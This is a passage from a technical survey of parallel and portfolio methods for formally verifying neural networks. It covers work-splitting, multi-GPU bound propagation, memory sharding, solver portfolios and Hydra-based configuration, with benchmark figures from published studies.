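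Even with every core in use, about 90% of the computing time was spent moving sets through the network, so sharing work took little time. The server finished roughly 32,000 sets a second, each after passing through up to 300 neurons. A central queue accessed after every neuron would probably have become a bottleneck.

The same experiments show the value of improving the single-threaded solver before parallelizing it. On one UNSAT query, the basic version took 561 seconds. A better search order and bounds that take less computation cut this to 58 seconds, a nearly tenfold speedup. Running 12 threads on the laptop's six cores then cut it to 12 seconds, a further speedup of 4.8.

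### Working in rounds

Another way to avoid uneven loads is to give every worker a small task of about the same size, wait for all of them to finish, and repeat. Little time is lost waiting if the tasks turn out to be similar.

The verifier NNV also pushes sets through a network, one layer at a time. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, by Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, describes a parallel loop over the sets that enter a layer. Each worker takes a set, multiplies it by the layer's weights, and cuts it at every unstable neuron. When the loop has finished, the next layer starts with the resulting sets.

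This is easy to program, but it leaves workers idle in two places. The search begins with a single set, so only one worker is busy in the first layer unless the user splits the input region beforehand. In later layers, one set may cross many more unstable neurons than the others, and the other workers have to wait for it to finish. In *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Tran, Musau and colleagues state that the running time of an earlier version falls linearly with the number of cores, but that can hold only in layers with plenty of sets of similar difficulty. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues found the exact star-set method about 19 times faster than Reluplex on a multi-core machine, but this compares two algorithms, so it is not a parallel speedup.

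VeriStable uses much smaller tasks. It extends NeuralSAT, a verifier based on the methods of Boolean satisfiability solvers (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023, *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*). NeuralSAT picks a phase for one neuron after another, works out what follows, and records a conflict clause when it finds an impossible combination of phases. It follows one branch at a time and backtracks after a conflict.

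*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) changed this so that VeriStable processes up to n open sub-queries in parallel in each round. Each worker tightens the bounds once, then either closes its sub-query or splits it on one more neuron, rather than solving it completely. Every task therefore extends the search tree by a single level, so the loads are roughly equal. After each round, VeriStable pools the conflict clauses from all the tasks and uses them to prune the next round.

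The drawback is that a clause found early in a round can't help the other tasks until the round ends. The first rounds also have few sub-queries to process in parallel. Duong and colleagues set n to 4,000 on all their benchmarks. A round can at most double the number of open sub-queries, so it takes at least 12 rounds to reach that many. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) uses the same round structure. Its pseudocode takes a batch of n sub-queries from one pool, splits them all, and bounds the halves together.

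Duong and colleagues measured the effect of each change using 51 UNSAT queries on MNIST networks. They had removed every query that α,β-CROWN or another leading verifier could solve within 200 seconds, and those that no tool could solve. Each query had a limit of 900 seconds on a machine with 64 cores and one graphics processor. In the table, stabilisation means solving small optimisation problems to settle the phases of unstable neurons before splitting on them. A restart begins the search again with a different order of splits but keeps the conflict clauses. The average times include the timeouts.

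| Version | Queries solved (of 51) | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 |
| Stabilisation | 6 | 833 |
| Parallel rounds | 14 | 713 |
| Parallel rounds + restarts | 17 | 741 |
| Parallel rounds + stabilisation | 38 | 431 |
| All three | 48 | 330 |

Parallel rounds alone added 10 solved queries and stabilisation alone added 2, but together they added 34. Duong and colleagues' explanation is that stabilisation makes the search tree narrower, so a round of fixed width covers more of it. This is plausible, and it suggests that parallel search and better pruning are worth developing together. The experiment did not vary the number of cores or test parallel rounds without the pooled clauses, so the speedup per worker and the contribution of pooling are unknown.

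### Which part to solve first

Solving the parts in a good order can end the search almost immediately when the query is SAT. The order makes little difference to the amount of work on an UNSAT query, unless the solver learns conflict clauses and a clause learned early closes later leaves.

Depth-first search always continues with the deepest open sub-query, while breadth-first search finishes each level before starting the next. Bak and colleagues tried both on 180 ACAS Xu queries with a ten-minute limit. Breadth-first search solved about 90 and depth-first search about 120. The difference came mainly from SAT queries, where depth-first search often reached a violating output quickly. On UNSAT queries, the two took similar times.

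Depth-first search also needs much less memory than breadth-first search. With two-way splits, it leaves one sibling waiting at each level, so at depth 30 it stores about 30 sub-queries, while breadth-first search could store about a billion.

Best-first search ranks the open sub-queries by some estimate and takes the most promising one. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) ranks sub-queries that are more likely to contain a counterexample first, and combines this ranking with Monte Carlo tree search, which divides its effort between promising branches and branches it has hardly explored. This approach makes sense when a counterexample seems likely, but its memory use is harder to predict because the search jumps around the tree and leaves sub-queries open at many depths.

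Several workers can combine these orders by each searching depth-first within its own part, which keeps memory low, while the parts come from different regions of the tree. When a worker gives tasks away, those nearest the root are usually the better choice because they tend to contain more work and so keep the receiver busy for longer.

### Stopping at the first counterexample

The simplest way to stop the other workers after a SAT answer is a shared flag that each one checks between bounding steps. A worker in the middle of a long linear program won't check the flag until the solve finishes, so killing the process may be better. On rented machines, a worker left running after the answer is known still costs money.

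Stopping early makes the speedup on SAT queries erratic. In Bak and colleagues' results for one ACAS Xu property, going from one thread to 12 cut the time on one network from 94 seconds to 2, a speedup of 47 on six physical cores. On another network the time fell only from 26 seconds to 21, and on a third it rose from 2 seconds to 5. The speedup of 47 probably occurred because one of the threads started close to a counterexample that a single thread would have reached much later. Evaluations should therefore report SAT and UNSAT times separately.

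### Memory and lost workers

Each worker needs memory for its own copy of the solver and its open sub-queries, so memory may run out before cores do. Wu and colleagues allowed 8 GB for one core and 64 GB for eight. Bak and colleagues' 48-core server also had 8 GB per core, or 384 GB in total. The CPU-only machine at the 2026 competition had 256 GB for 64 virtual cores, or 4 GB each. A reasonable way to choose the number of workers is to run one on a hard part, measure its peak memory, and divide the available memory, less a safety margin, by that peak.

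Solver design can reduce memory use. The older Marabou saved its entire table of linear equations at every split so that it could restore the table when it backtracked. In version 2.0, a split changes only the bounds on variables, and Wu and colleagues report that this drastically reduced memory use.

If a worker fails before returning an answer, the scheduler must treat its part as unsolved, because dropping it would leave a gap in the partition. A safe scheduler keeps each part on record until an answer arrives and puts it back in the queue if the worker fails. Running a part twice takes extra time but does not affect correctness. If the worker ran out of memory, the same part will probably fail again, so it is better to split it first or give it to a machine with more memory.

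### Using several machines

Splitting over machines works the same way, except that the workers don't share memory. Wu and colleagues built a version of Split-and-Conquer on gg, a platform that runs a computation as a graph of small tasks, each a program that reads and writes files. A task runs Marabou on one sub-query with a time limit. If Marabou finishes in time, the task returns the answer. Otherwise it splits the sub-query and returns a new task for each part, which gg adds to the graph. The tasks can run as processes on one computer or on AWS Lambda, a cloud service that starts short-lived workers on demand.

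They compared this version with the ordinary multi-threaded Marabou on five of the hardest UNSAT ACAS Xu queries that four cores could solve within two hours. The versions, including the one on Lambda, took similar times when given the same number of workers, between 4 and 16. Passing sub-queries as files therefore added little overhead at this scale. They also ran the Lambda version with up to 1,000 workers.

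Few systems of this kind seem to exist, and the 2020 version is still the best-documented example of one query spread over many ordinary processors. Recent work more often adds graphics processors. *FocusBranch* (2026), a verifier for attacks that change only a few pixels, runs its branch-and-bound on several of them, which its developers treat as routine rather than as a contribution. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) also concerns verification across several devices.

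The annual competition gives developers little reason to build cluster versions. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran every tool on a single cloud machine with at most one graphics processor. Ten of the 13 tools used a machine with a graphics processor. The other three, including nnenum, chose the 64-core machine without one and finished ninth, eleventh and twelfth. These placings reflect the algorithms as well as the hardware, since one of the three was SuperSimple.

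Anyone with a cluster of ordinary machines will therefore probably have to write their own scheduler. Marabou 2.0 makes this easier because it can save a query to a file and load it again. A central program can split the query, save each part to a file, send the files to the machines, and apply the Split-and-Conquer rules to the answers.

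## Spreading one query over several graphics processors

A CPU core usually works on one sub-query for seconds or minutes, so an extra core needs only one more sub-query to be useful. A graphics processor has thousands of small arithmetic units that carry out the same operation on different numbers, so it works best on a large batch of sub-queries. Adding a second graphics processor may therefore require thousands more sub-queries to be useful. Each graphics processor also has its own limited memory, which must hold the network and everything the solver stores about the batch.

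### Solving sub-queries in batches

Bound propagation suits graphics processors because it consists mostly of multiplying by the network's weights. The sub-queries of one query all share those weights and differ only in their constraints, so a solver can stack them and multiply the whole stack in one operation. In each round, the solver of De Palma and colleagues takes the B open sub-queries furthest from a proof, splits each in two, and bounds all 2B halves together. They used values of B from 100 to 1,600. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that α,β-CROWN processes tens of thousands of sub-queries at once on one device.

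*Fast and Complete* compared a batched verifier with an earlier one that solved linear programs. On the easiest set of image queries, the earlier verifier averaged 585 branches and 523 seconds per query. The batched one averaged 2,589 branches and 12 seconds, so it was 44 times faster despite searching a larger tree. Part of this speedup came from using bounds that take less computation, and the rest came from batching.

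Fewer sub-queries fit in a batch when the network is larger. *FocusBranch* used batches of up to 4,000 on fully connected networks and a few hundred on most convolutional ones, but only 5 on a convolutional network with 34,688 neurons.

Some work stays on the CPU because bound propagation does not check whether the phases fixed in a sub-query are compatible. If two neurons always receive the same sum, no input can make one strictly active and the other strictly inactive, but the solver may still create a sub-query with those phases and fail to close it. *Fast and Complete* therefore uses linear programming when its open list reaches 12,000 sub-queries. *FocusBranch* passes its unresolved leaves to an exact solver on the CPU, and 7.4% of the queries it verified needed this at least once. A machine with several graphics processors still needs enough CPU cores for this work.

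### Dividing the open list

Each device can hold a full copy of the network and take a share of the open list, so that together the devices bound more sub-queries per second. They run the same batched loop independently, exchange sub-queries when one runs short, and stop when any of them finds a counterexample. They need to communicate very little, because they can send a sub-query as the list of phases fixed so far, from which the receiving device can recompute the bounds.

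A second device helps only when the open list is too long for one batch. Suppose a device takes one second to bound a batch of up to 4,096 sub-queries, whether or not the batch is full, and that all sub-queries close only at the last level of the tree. The first 13 levels contain 1, 2, 4, ..., 4,096 sub-queries, so each level fits in one batch and any extra devices are idle.

| Levels in the tree | Sub-queries bounded | One device (s) | Two devices (s) | Four devices (s) | Speedup on four |
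|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8,191 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 65,535 | 27 | 20 | 17 | 1.6 |
| 21 | 2,097,151 | 523 | 268 | 141 | 3.7 |

A query with 65,535 sub-queries would keep four CPU cores busy almost the whole time, yet it gains little from four graphics processors. Real batches take longer as they fill up, so the example exaggerates the effect somewhat. Logging the length of the open list in every round can show whether a second device is worth buying or renting. If the list rarely exceeds one batch, the second device would be better used on another query.

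No publication from 2025 or 2026 appears to report directly how much sooner a verification query finishes on several graphics processors than on one. The annual competition can't measure this because it runs each tool on a single device. Ladner and colleagues also give a tool the same points for any correct answer within the time limit, however quickly it arrives.

*FocusBranch* comes closest to measuring the effect of using several devices. The paper compares its verifier with CoVerD+top-t-GP, an earlier verifier for the same few-pixel attacks, on four H100 graphics processors, then repeats many of the runs on one device with all parallelism turned off. Of 740 queries that allowed five changed pixels, CoVerD+top-t-GP verified 375 on four devices and 263 on one. FocusBranch verified 641 on four and 300 on one, but on one device it also lost its batching and most of the samples it uses to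 plan the search. CoVerD+top-t-GP never batches, so its results come closer to isolating the effect of the extra devices.

Its published times also allow a rough estimate of speedup. In two groups of queries that allowed six changed pixels, CoVerD+top-t-GP verified as many queries on one device as on four. Moving from one device to four cut the mean time from 124.7 seconds to 33.1 for 19 queries on one network, and from 1,247 seconds to 329 for two queries on another. Both speedups are about 3.8, an efficiency of about 0.95.

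That is a good result, but it is based on 21 queries, and the two runs may not have verified the same ones. Turning off parallelism may also have reduced the number of solver processes on the CPU. A verifier that doesn't batch needs only four open sub-queries to occupy four devices, so its efficiency is probably higher than a batched verifier's would be on the same search tree.

Batching made a larger difference than the number of devices. On convolutional networks, FocusBranch was only 1.1 times as fast as CoVerD+top-t-GP when neither used parallelism, but 11.5 times as fast on the same groups of queries when both used four devices and FocusBranch also batched. The first thing to check is therefore whether the solver fully uses the device it already has.

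### Dividing the network

Copying the full network to every device works only if the network fits on one device. Current benchmark networks rarely exceed that limit. The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, which take about 0.55 GB at four bytes each, while the available graphics processors had 16 or 24 GB of memory. But a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 GB for its weights, plus memory for the solver's own data.

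In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques used to train large models to auto_LiRPA, the library underlying α,β-CROWN. They tested both on two devices with 48 GB of memory each.

**Tensor parallelism** divides the calculation inside a layer. With two devices, each holds the weights for half of the layer's neurons and the matching half of the next layer's weights. Each device computes partial sums for the next layer, and the devices add them together. The technique also divides the bound matrices, which hold the coefficients relating the output bound to each layer's neurons. On the network with 262,144 hidden neurons, peak memory fell from 26,826 MB on one device to 13,513 MB on each of two, a reduction by a factor of 1.985 compared with an ideal of 2.

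The drawback is looser bounds in deeper networks. The straight-line bounds on each ReLU depend on the neuron's limits l and u. Computing tight limits inside a divided pair of layers would require another backward pass, with the devices communicating at every step. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval arithmetic instead.

They illustrate the loss with the same inputs and sums as the earlier two-neuron example:

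y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2.

Interval arithmetic correctly puts both y1 and y2 between −2 and 2. When they are added, x2 cancels, so y1 + y2 = 2·x1, which also lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic treats y1 and y2 as independent and gives −4 to 4, twice the true width.

The error grows with depth. Suppose the network repeats this layer, taking the sum and difference each time, with no ReLUs in between. Every two layers double the true range but quadruple the range that interval arithmetic computes. After six layers, the true limits are −8 and 8, but the computed limits are −64 and 64.

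The results on the real networks were similar. With one divided pair of layers, the bounds matched those from a single device to within rounding error. With two pairs, the largest differences were between 2.5 and 5.6, depending on the network, and with three pairs they reached 792. The bounds were still sound, but a difference of hundreds is probably much larger than the margin between two class scores, and a solver would need many more splits to make up for it.

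**Fully sharded data parallelism** divides only the stored weights. Each device keeps half of every weight matrix. Just before a layer's calculation, the devices exchange halves so that each has the full matrix. Each device then performs the same arithmetic as a single device would and discards the borrowed half. In all eight test cases, the bounds were identical down to the last bit.

This saves less memory, because the bound matrices stay whole and each device must briefly hold one full weight matrix. The table shows the memory used on one device before the bound calculation and at its peak.

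| Hidden layer width | Layers | Before: single device (MB) | Before: sharded (MB) | Peak: single device (MB) | Peak: sharded (MB) | Peak saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4 | 2,272 | 417 | 3,800 | 2,527 | 34% |
| 8,192 | 4 | 8,760 | 1,594 | 14,759 | 9,782 | 34% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 9,721 | 930 | 16,726 | 10,232 | 39% |

For widths of 1,024 or less, the peak saving was negligible.

Sharding reduced the memory in use before the calculation by more than 80%, although dividing the weights between two devices can save only half of the memory they occupy. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the rest of the saving to extra buffers that only the single-device version creates. Freeing those buffers might therefore achieve some of the saving on one device.

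They also give a simple model of the peak. For d square layers of width h, P devices and C bound matrices in memory at the same time, it is roughly

h²·(d/P + 1 + C),

compared with h²·(d + C) on a single device. Only the first term shrinks as devices are added. With four layers and four bound matrices, the model gives a saving of 12.5% on two devices and never more than 37.5%, however many there are. The measured savings are larger than the model predicts, probably in part because of those buffers, but the diminishing returns should still apply.

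### What fills the memory during the search

These savings come from computing bounds once, without branch-and-bound. During the search, most of the memory goes to something else. A solver needs a lower line for each unstable neuron as well as an upper one, and it can use

ReLU(z) ≥ αz

for any slope α between 0 and 1. If z is positive, the left side is z, which is at least αz. If z is negative, the left side is zero and the right side is negative or zero. Every choice of α is therefore sound, but some give much tighter bounds than others, so α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes step by step to improve the bound.

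The best slopes depend on which phases a sub-query has fixed, so each sub-query needs its own set. The solver also keeps separate slopes for each quantity it bounds. The memory for slopes therefore grows with the number of neurons, the number of bounded quantities and the batch size, while the whole batch shares one copy of the weights.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran ten rounds of branch-and-bound on a six-layer MNIST network with about 1.5 MB of weights. With a batch of 512, peak memory was 212 MB on a single device and 216 MB on each of two devices with sharded weights. With a batch of 4,096, the figures were 1,537 MB and 1,541 MB. Sharding did not reduce peak memory, and exchanging the weights added about 4 MB. Each extra sub-query took about 0.37 MB, based on the difference between the two batch sizes, so halving the weights on each device would free enough memory for only two more sub-queries.

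A larger convolutional network gave the same result. It had about 95 MB of weights and over 4 GB of slopes, and sharding raised peak memory from 4,611 MB to 4,642 MB per device. The solver proved that query without splitting it, so slopes can take up most of the memory even before the search begins.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest dividing the slopes between devices as the next step. When a batch contains many sub-queries, dividing the open list already does this, because each device stores slopes only for its own sub-queries. Using a smaller batch also reduces memory use on a single device, but requires more rounds. Dividing the slopes of one sub-query is worthwhile only if that sub-query doesn't fit on a device by itself.

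None of these results shows a speedup. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured memory and bound quality, and an apparent 27-fold advantage in early runs came from giving the two versions different workloads. In the sharded branch-and-bound runs, each device needed about as much memory as the single device did, which indicates that each processed the whole batch. If so, the second device repeats the first one's calculations, and exchanging weights adds time, so the query would probably finish slightly later than on one device with enough memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin plan future work on testing four or eight devices and on dividing the search itself to save time.

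## Running several solvers at once

The methods so far split the query among processors. A portfolio instead gives each processor the whole query and runs a different solver on each, or the same solver with different settings. It takes the first answer and stops the other solvers. A short script can run a portfolio, since there is no need to partition the query or change the solvers.

### When a portfolio helps

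Suppose solvers A, B and C each run on one core with a limit of 100 seconds per query. The table gives their running times on four queries. The totals count a timeout as 100 seconds.

| Query | A (s) | B (s) | C (s) | Virtual best solver (s) | Portfolio, wall-clock (s) | Portfolio, CPU (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 80 | timeout | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | timeout | 10 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
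| 3 | 60 | timeout | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| 4 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 185 | 215 | 235 | 50 | 50 | 150 |

Each solver alone fails to solve one of the four queries. The portfolio solves all four in 50 seconds of wall-clock time, which matches the virtual best solver, a hypothetical selector that picks the fastest solver for each query. A real portfolio would be a little slower because the solvers compete for memory. The portfolio also uses three times as much CPU time as the virtual best solver, because two of the three cores do unneeded work.

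Even so, 150 CPU seconds is less than the 185 that A would use alone, because A wastes 100 seconds on query 2. A portfolio of k solvers uses k times the CPU time of its fastest solver, so it saves CPU time on a query only if that solver is more than k times as fast as the one you would otherwise have run. On query 4, the portfolio uses 60 CPU seconds instead of A's 20 and finishes no sooner.

A portfolio can solve more queries than its best member only if its solvers fail on different queries. If B and C also timed out on query 2, running all three would use three times the compute and still leave the query unsolved. So a weak solver that handles a few queries that the others can't may be a better addition than a strong one that fails on the same queries as the others.

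### Do verifiers fail on different queries?

*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) compared eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, with 100 robustness properties per classifier. Five ran on one CPU core and three on a GPU, all with default settings and a limit of one hour per query. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

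Besides counting solved queries, König measured each verifier's marginal contribution, the number of queries the full portfolio would lose without it. In the example above, this is zero for A, B and C, because any two of them solve every query. They are still useful as a group, since removing two of them loses a query.

The Shapley value deals with this by averaging a solver's contribution over every order in which the solvers could join the portfolio. When contribution is measured by the number of queries solved, a simpler calculation gives the same result. Each solved query is worth one point, split equally among the solvers that can solve it. A gets half a point for query 1, half for query 3 and a third for query 4, or 4/3 in total. B and C also get 4/3 each.

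The table shows König's results for the CPU verifiers on ReLU networks. There were 2,500 queries about MNIST networks and 2,500 about networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. VeriNet combines bound propagation with a search for counterexamples, and BaBSB is an early branch-and-bound solver by Bunel and colleagues. In the table, "Only this one" means the marginal contribution.

| Verifier | MNIST: solved | MNIST: only this one | CIFAR-10: solved | CIFAR-10: only this one |
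|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 16 | 841 | 31 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 18 | 76 | 8 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| Neurify | 871 | 26 | 915 | 119 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 23 | 307 | 0 |
| All five together | 1,913 | 103 | 972 | 158 |

Of the queries, 261 could each be solved by only one of the five verifiers. BaBSB solved by far the fewest MNIST queries, but it was the only verifier that could solve 23 of them, compared with 16 for the top-ranked VeriNet. Only 42 MNIST queries and no CIFAR-10 queries could be solved by all five.

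These totals overstate what a portfolio would gain over a single verifier given the same total computing time, because the portfolio's verifiers have to share that time. König therefore compared two verifiers running for 1,800 seconds each with one running for 3,600. On MNIST, VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 queries, only 18 more than VeriNet alone. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, 48 more than Neurify alone and close to the 972 that all five verifiers could solve with an hour each. The MNIST pair solved many of the same queries and could not have solved the 69 that only Marabou, Neurify or BaBSB solved. The two verifiers with the highest individual scores are therefore not always the best pair.

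Some of these differences have little to do with search. Neurify rejected many MNIST networks because of their input format, and most of the CPU verifiers' failures on CIFAR-10 were errors related to the network's structure. A portfolio also helps with such failures, but a software update might fix them.

The verifiers that run on graphics processors also differed in which queries they solved. On CIFAR-10, BaDNB, a solver by De Palma and colleagues, solved 2,332 of the 2,500 queries, including 250 that neither α,β-CROWN nor a third verifier, MN-BaB, could solve. On MNIST, BaDNB solved only 1,188, partly because it could not handle some of the networks, while α,β-CROWN solved 2,247.

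CPU verifiers can still be useful alongside verifiers that run on graphics processors. On 600 queries about MNIST networks that use the smooth tanh function instead of ReLU, VeriNet solved 556 on one CPU core and α,β-CROWN solved 319 on a graphics processor. A machine with a graphics processor often has idle CPU cores, so adding a CPU verifier takes few extra resources.

König also found that a portfolio of the graphics processor verifiers would have gained very little in the 2022 competition, because α,β-CROWN outperformed the others on nearly everything. König attributes this to the competition using only 17 networks for this kind of property. Tuning probably mattered as well, because competitors adapt their tools to the benchmarks in advance, whereas König ran every tool without tuning it. Someone who has tuned one strong verifier for a fixed family of queries should expect a smaller gain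 from a portfolio than König reported.

In the 2026 results, α,β-CROWN solved at least as many queries as any other tool on most benchmarks. But the results that Ladner and colleagues published also include queries that only one tool solved. On 45 queries about traffic sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, the second-placed tool Vibecheck found 22, and PyRAT found one. No other tool solved any, so α,β-CROWN alone solved at least 13 of the 36.

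On the benchmark of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, however, ACT proved all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT came tenth overall. Across the main track, α,β-CROWN left 209 queries without a correct answer, so adding ACT could have settled at least 77 of them, more than a third. But the organisers marked 10 of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect. A portfolio accepts the first answer it receives, so it returns a wrong answer if one of its solvers produces that answer first.

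Solvers can also complement one another by being fast on different queries. On one ACAS Xu query in the same competition, nnenum took 0.99 seconds and PyRAT took 2.06. On another, nnenum took 38.9 seconds and PyRAT took 2.12.

### Building a portfolio automatically

A portfolio can also consist of one solver with different settings. In 2022 König, Hoos and van Rijn applied this idea to verifiers based on mixed-integer programming, which handles linear problems where some variables must be whole numbers. Such a verifier gives each unstable neuron a variable that is 0 when the neuron is inactive and 1 when active, then passes the query to a general-purpose solver, in this case the commercial program Gurobi.

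The 2022 study varied 62 of the many Gurobi settings that affect its speed. No single configuration improved average speed much. König reports that one configuration could be 500 times as fast as the default on one query but time out on another that the default solved.

They therefore used Hydra, a method that builds a portfolio one setting at a time:

1. Start with an empty portfolio and search for the setting with the best average time on a set of training queries. Add it.
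2. Search again, but score each candidate setting by how fast the portfolio would be with it included.
3. Add the best candidate and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
4. Drop any additions that did not help on a separate set of validation queries.

The score in step 2 is the sum over all training queries q of

min(time of the candidate on q, time of the current portfolio on q).

Being slow on a query that the portfolio already solves quickly therefore does not count against a candidate. Suppose the portfolio contains only setting A, with a total of 185 seconds. Adding setting B would lower the total to 95 seconds, and adding setting C would lower it to 130. A slightly faster copy of A, with times of 4, 100, 58 and 19 seconds, has the best total of any single setting, but adding it would lower the portfolio's total only to 181. Hydra therefore adds B, and in the next round it adds C, which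 lowers the total to 50.

The search for settings used SMAC, a program that chooses which settings to try next based on the results of earlier ones. Hydra ran for four rounds, each with two 24-hour searches, so training took 192 hours. For each MNIST network, training used 92 queries and validation used 92. The finished portfolio ran each setting on its own core.

König, Hoos and van Rijn tested the method on two verifiers, MIPVerify and Venus. Every version of MIPVerify had a CPU budget of 38,400 seconds per query, and every version of Venus had 14,400. PAR10 is like PAR-2 but counts a timeout as ten times the limit. The study calculated it only over queries that at least one of the compared versions solved.

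| Verifier and queries | Version | Cores | Timeouts | PAR10 (CPU s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, robustly trained MNIST network | default | 32 | 21.29% | 39,772 |
| | default | 4 | 17.74% | 22,065 |
| | default | 1 | 17.66% | 20,117 |
| | portfolio | 4 | 14.96% | 8,478 |
| MIPVerify, second MNIST network | default | 1 | 1.57% | 2,969 |
| | portfolio | 2 | 1.38% | 1,844 |
| Venus, robustly trained MNIST network | default | 1 | 9.76% | 6,534 |
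| | portfolio | 2 | 6.10% | 636 |
| Venus, second MNIST network | default | 2 | 1.63% | 1,975 |
| | portfolio | 2 | 0.58% | 272 |
| Venus, ACAS Xu | default | 2 | 1.75% | 1,314 |
| | portfolio | 2 | 1.17% | 443 |

The study reports improvements of up to 4.7-fold for MIPVerify and 10.3-fold for Venus. The MIPVerify figure compares the portfolio with Gurobi on 32 cores, which used its CPU budget poorly and solved fewer queries than Gurobi on one core. The improvement is 2.6-fold over the default on four cores, the same number the portfolio used.

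The study reports these as savings in CPU time, but they are ratios of PAR10 scores, and the penalty for timeouts can make up most of a score. For Venus on the robustly trained network, the default timed out on 379 queries that the portfolio solved, while the portfolio timed out on 15 that the default solved. If each timeout counts only as the 14,400 CPU seconds it used, the average is roughly 1,310 seconds for the default and 430 for the portfolio, which is still a considerable saving, about threefold.

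At that rate the portfolio saves about 880 CPU seconds per query, so it makes up for the 192 hours of training after roughly 800 queries, if the training used one core at a time. That is worthwhile for a test set of 10,000 images but not for a few dozen queries. The method also needs training queries that some setting can solve. The group left MIPVerify out of the ACAS Xu test because it timed out on more than 80% of the queries, and a search provides almost no useful information when nearly every setting times out.

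### From settings to whole verifiers

These two verifiers are now mainly of historical interest. Neither took part in the 2026 competition, though α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

Choosing settings is now a problem with the newer tools. Ladner and colleagues describe state-of-the-art verifiers as complex to configure and cite 2026 work by Kaulen and Hoos on configuring α,β-CROWN automatically. NeuralSAT's developers, by contrast, advertise that it needs no tuning.

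König proposed portfolios that mix different verifiers, each with its own settings, as a next step. Auto-Verify, an open-source Python package, lays the groundwork by installing several verifiers, running them through a common interface, and describing their settings in a form that a configurator can search. It also includes an implementation of Hydra. The package removes much of the tedious work of combining verifiers, which often need conflicting software libraries and accept different network formats.

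Some verifiers contain a small portfolio of methods. Agate, a new entry in 2026, ran a counterexample search and a complete branch-and-bound search in parallel. NNV runs its methods in sequence, first looking for counterexamples by simulation and then trying increasingly precise and computationally intensive proofs.

Running the solvers in sequence needs only one core. In the example, running A for 20 seconds, then B for 10, then C for 15 solves the four queries in 5, 30, 45 and 20 seconds. The total is 100 CPU seconds, compared with 150 for the parallel portfolio, but these limits rely on knowing the running times in advance, and limits taken from past queries would be less exact. Another way to save CPU time is to predict the best solver for each query and run only that one.

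### One solver with several random seeds

The simplest portfolio runs several copies of the same solver at once with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices. Marabou 2.0 has this option built in. This approach requires no second solver and no training, but it helps only if running times vary widely from seed to seed.

Suppose one run has probability S(t) of being unfinished after t seconds. The probability that k independent runs are all unfinished is then S(t)^k. The portfolio is much faster than a single run if the running time has a long tail, meaning that a fair share of runs take far longer than the rest, because it is unlikely that every run is a slow one. If every run takes exactly 60 seconds, the portfolio also takes 60 seconds.

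For example, let a run take 10 seconds with probability one half and 1,000 seconds otherwise.

| Seeds run in parallel | Mean wall-clock time (s) | Mean CPU time (s) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 505 | 505 | 1 |
| 2 | 257.5 | 515 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 71.9 | 287.5 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 13.9 | 110.9 | 36.4 |
| 16 | 10.0 | 160.2 | 50.4 |

With four or more seeds, the speedup exceeds the number of cores, so CPU time also falls. The benefit ends once a fast run is almost certain. Going from eight seeds to 16 saves four seconds and raises CPU time.

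An efficiency above 1 indicates that the single run was badly organised. One core that restarted with a new seed every 10 seconds would need two attempts on average, or 20 seconds, which is better than four cores without restarts. In practice nobody knows when to restart, and running seeds in parallel avoids having to choose a time.

Long tails can arise because early decisions affect everything below them in the search tree. On a SAT query, a seed that changes only the search order may be enough to avoid a slow run. On an UNSAT query, the seed must also change which neurons the solver splits on, or some other choice that affects the size of the tree.

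Running about 20 typical queries with eight seeds each will show whether seeds are worth using. The test is to compare the average time with the shortest for each query. If the two are close, the cores are better used for something else.

### When to split the query instead

Cores used to solve a partitioned query are not available to run a portfolio. If splitting a query over eight cores makes a solver s times as fast, a portfolio on those cores is better only if one of its members is more than s times as fast as that solver on one core. To beat the best eight-core speedup that Wu and colleagues measured on ACAS Xu, a portfolio would need a member more than 4.6 times as fast as their solver, which is possible on single queries but seems unlikely on average.

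Splitting is therefore the better choice for a hard UNSAT query when one solver is clearly the strongest, its time varies little between seeds, and a trial split produces parts that are much easier than the whole. Unlike a portfolio, it can also help when every available solver would time out on the full query. A portfolio is better when the queries are varied, when a counterexample seems likely, or when splitting produces parts as hard as the full query, as input splits did on Wu and colleagues' image networks.

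Portfolios and query splitting also combine well. Eight cores can run two different solvers, each with the query split over four cores. A system can also run a portfolio for the first minute, which solves the easy queries and many of the SAT ones, and then split whatever remains.

When hundreds of queries are waiting, giving each core its own query is usually better than running a portfolio or partitioning a query. No core then repeats another's work, and all of them stay busy until the queue is nearly empty. Portfolios and partitions become useful again for the last few hard queries, when most cores would otherwise be idle.

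## Predicting which solver suits a query

Predicting the fastest solver for each query would save the CPU time that a parallel portfolio wastes. Rice described this problem, called algorithm selection, in 1976, and selectors have since worked well for Boolean satisfiability.

### The procedure

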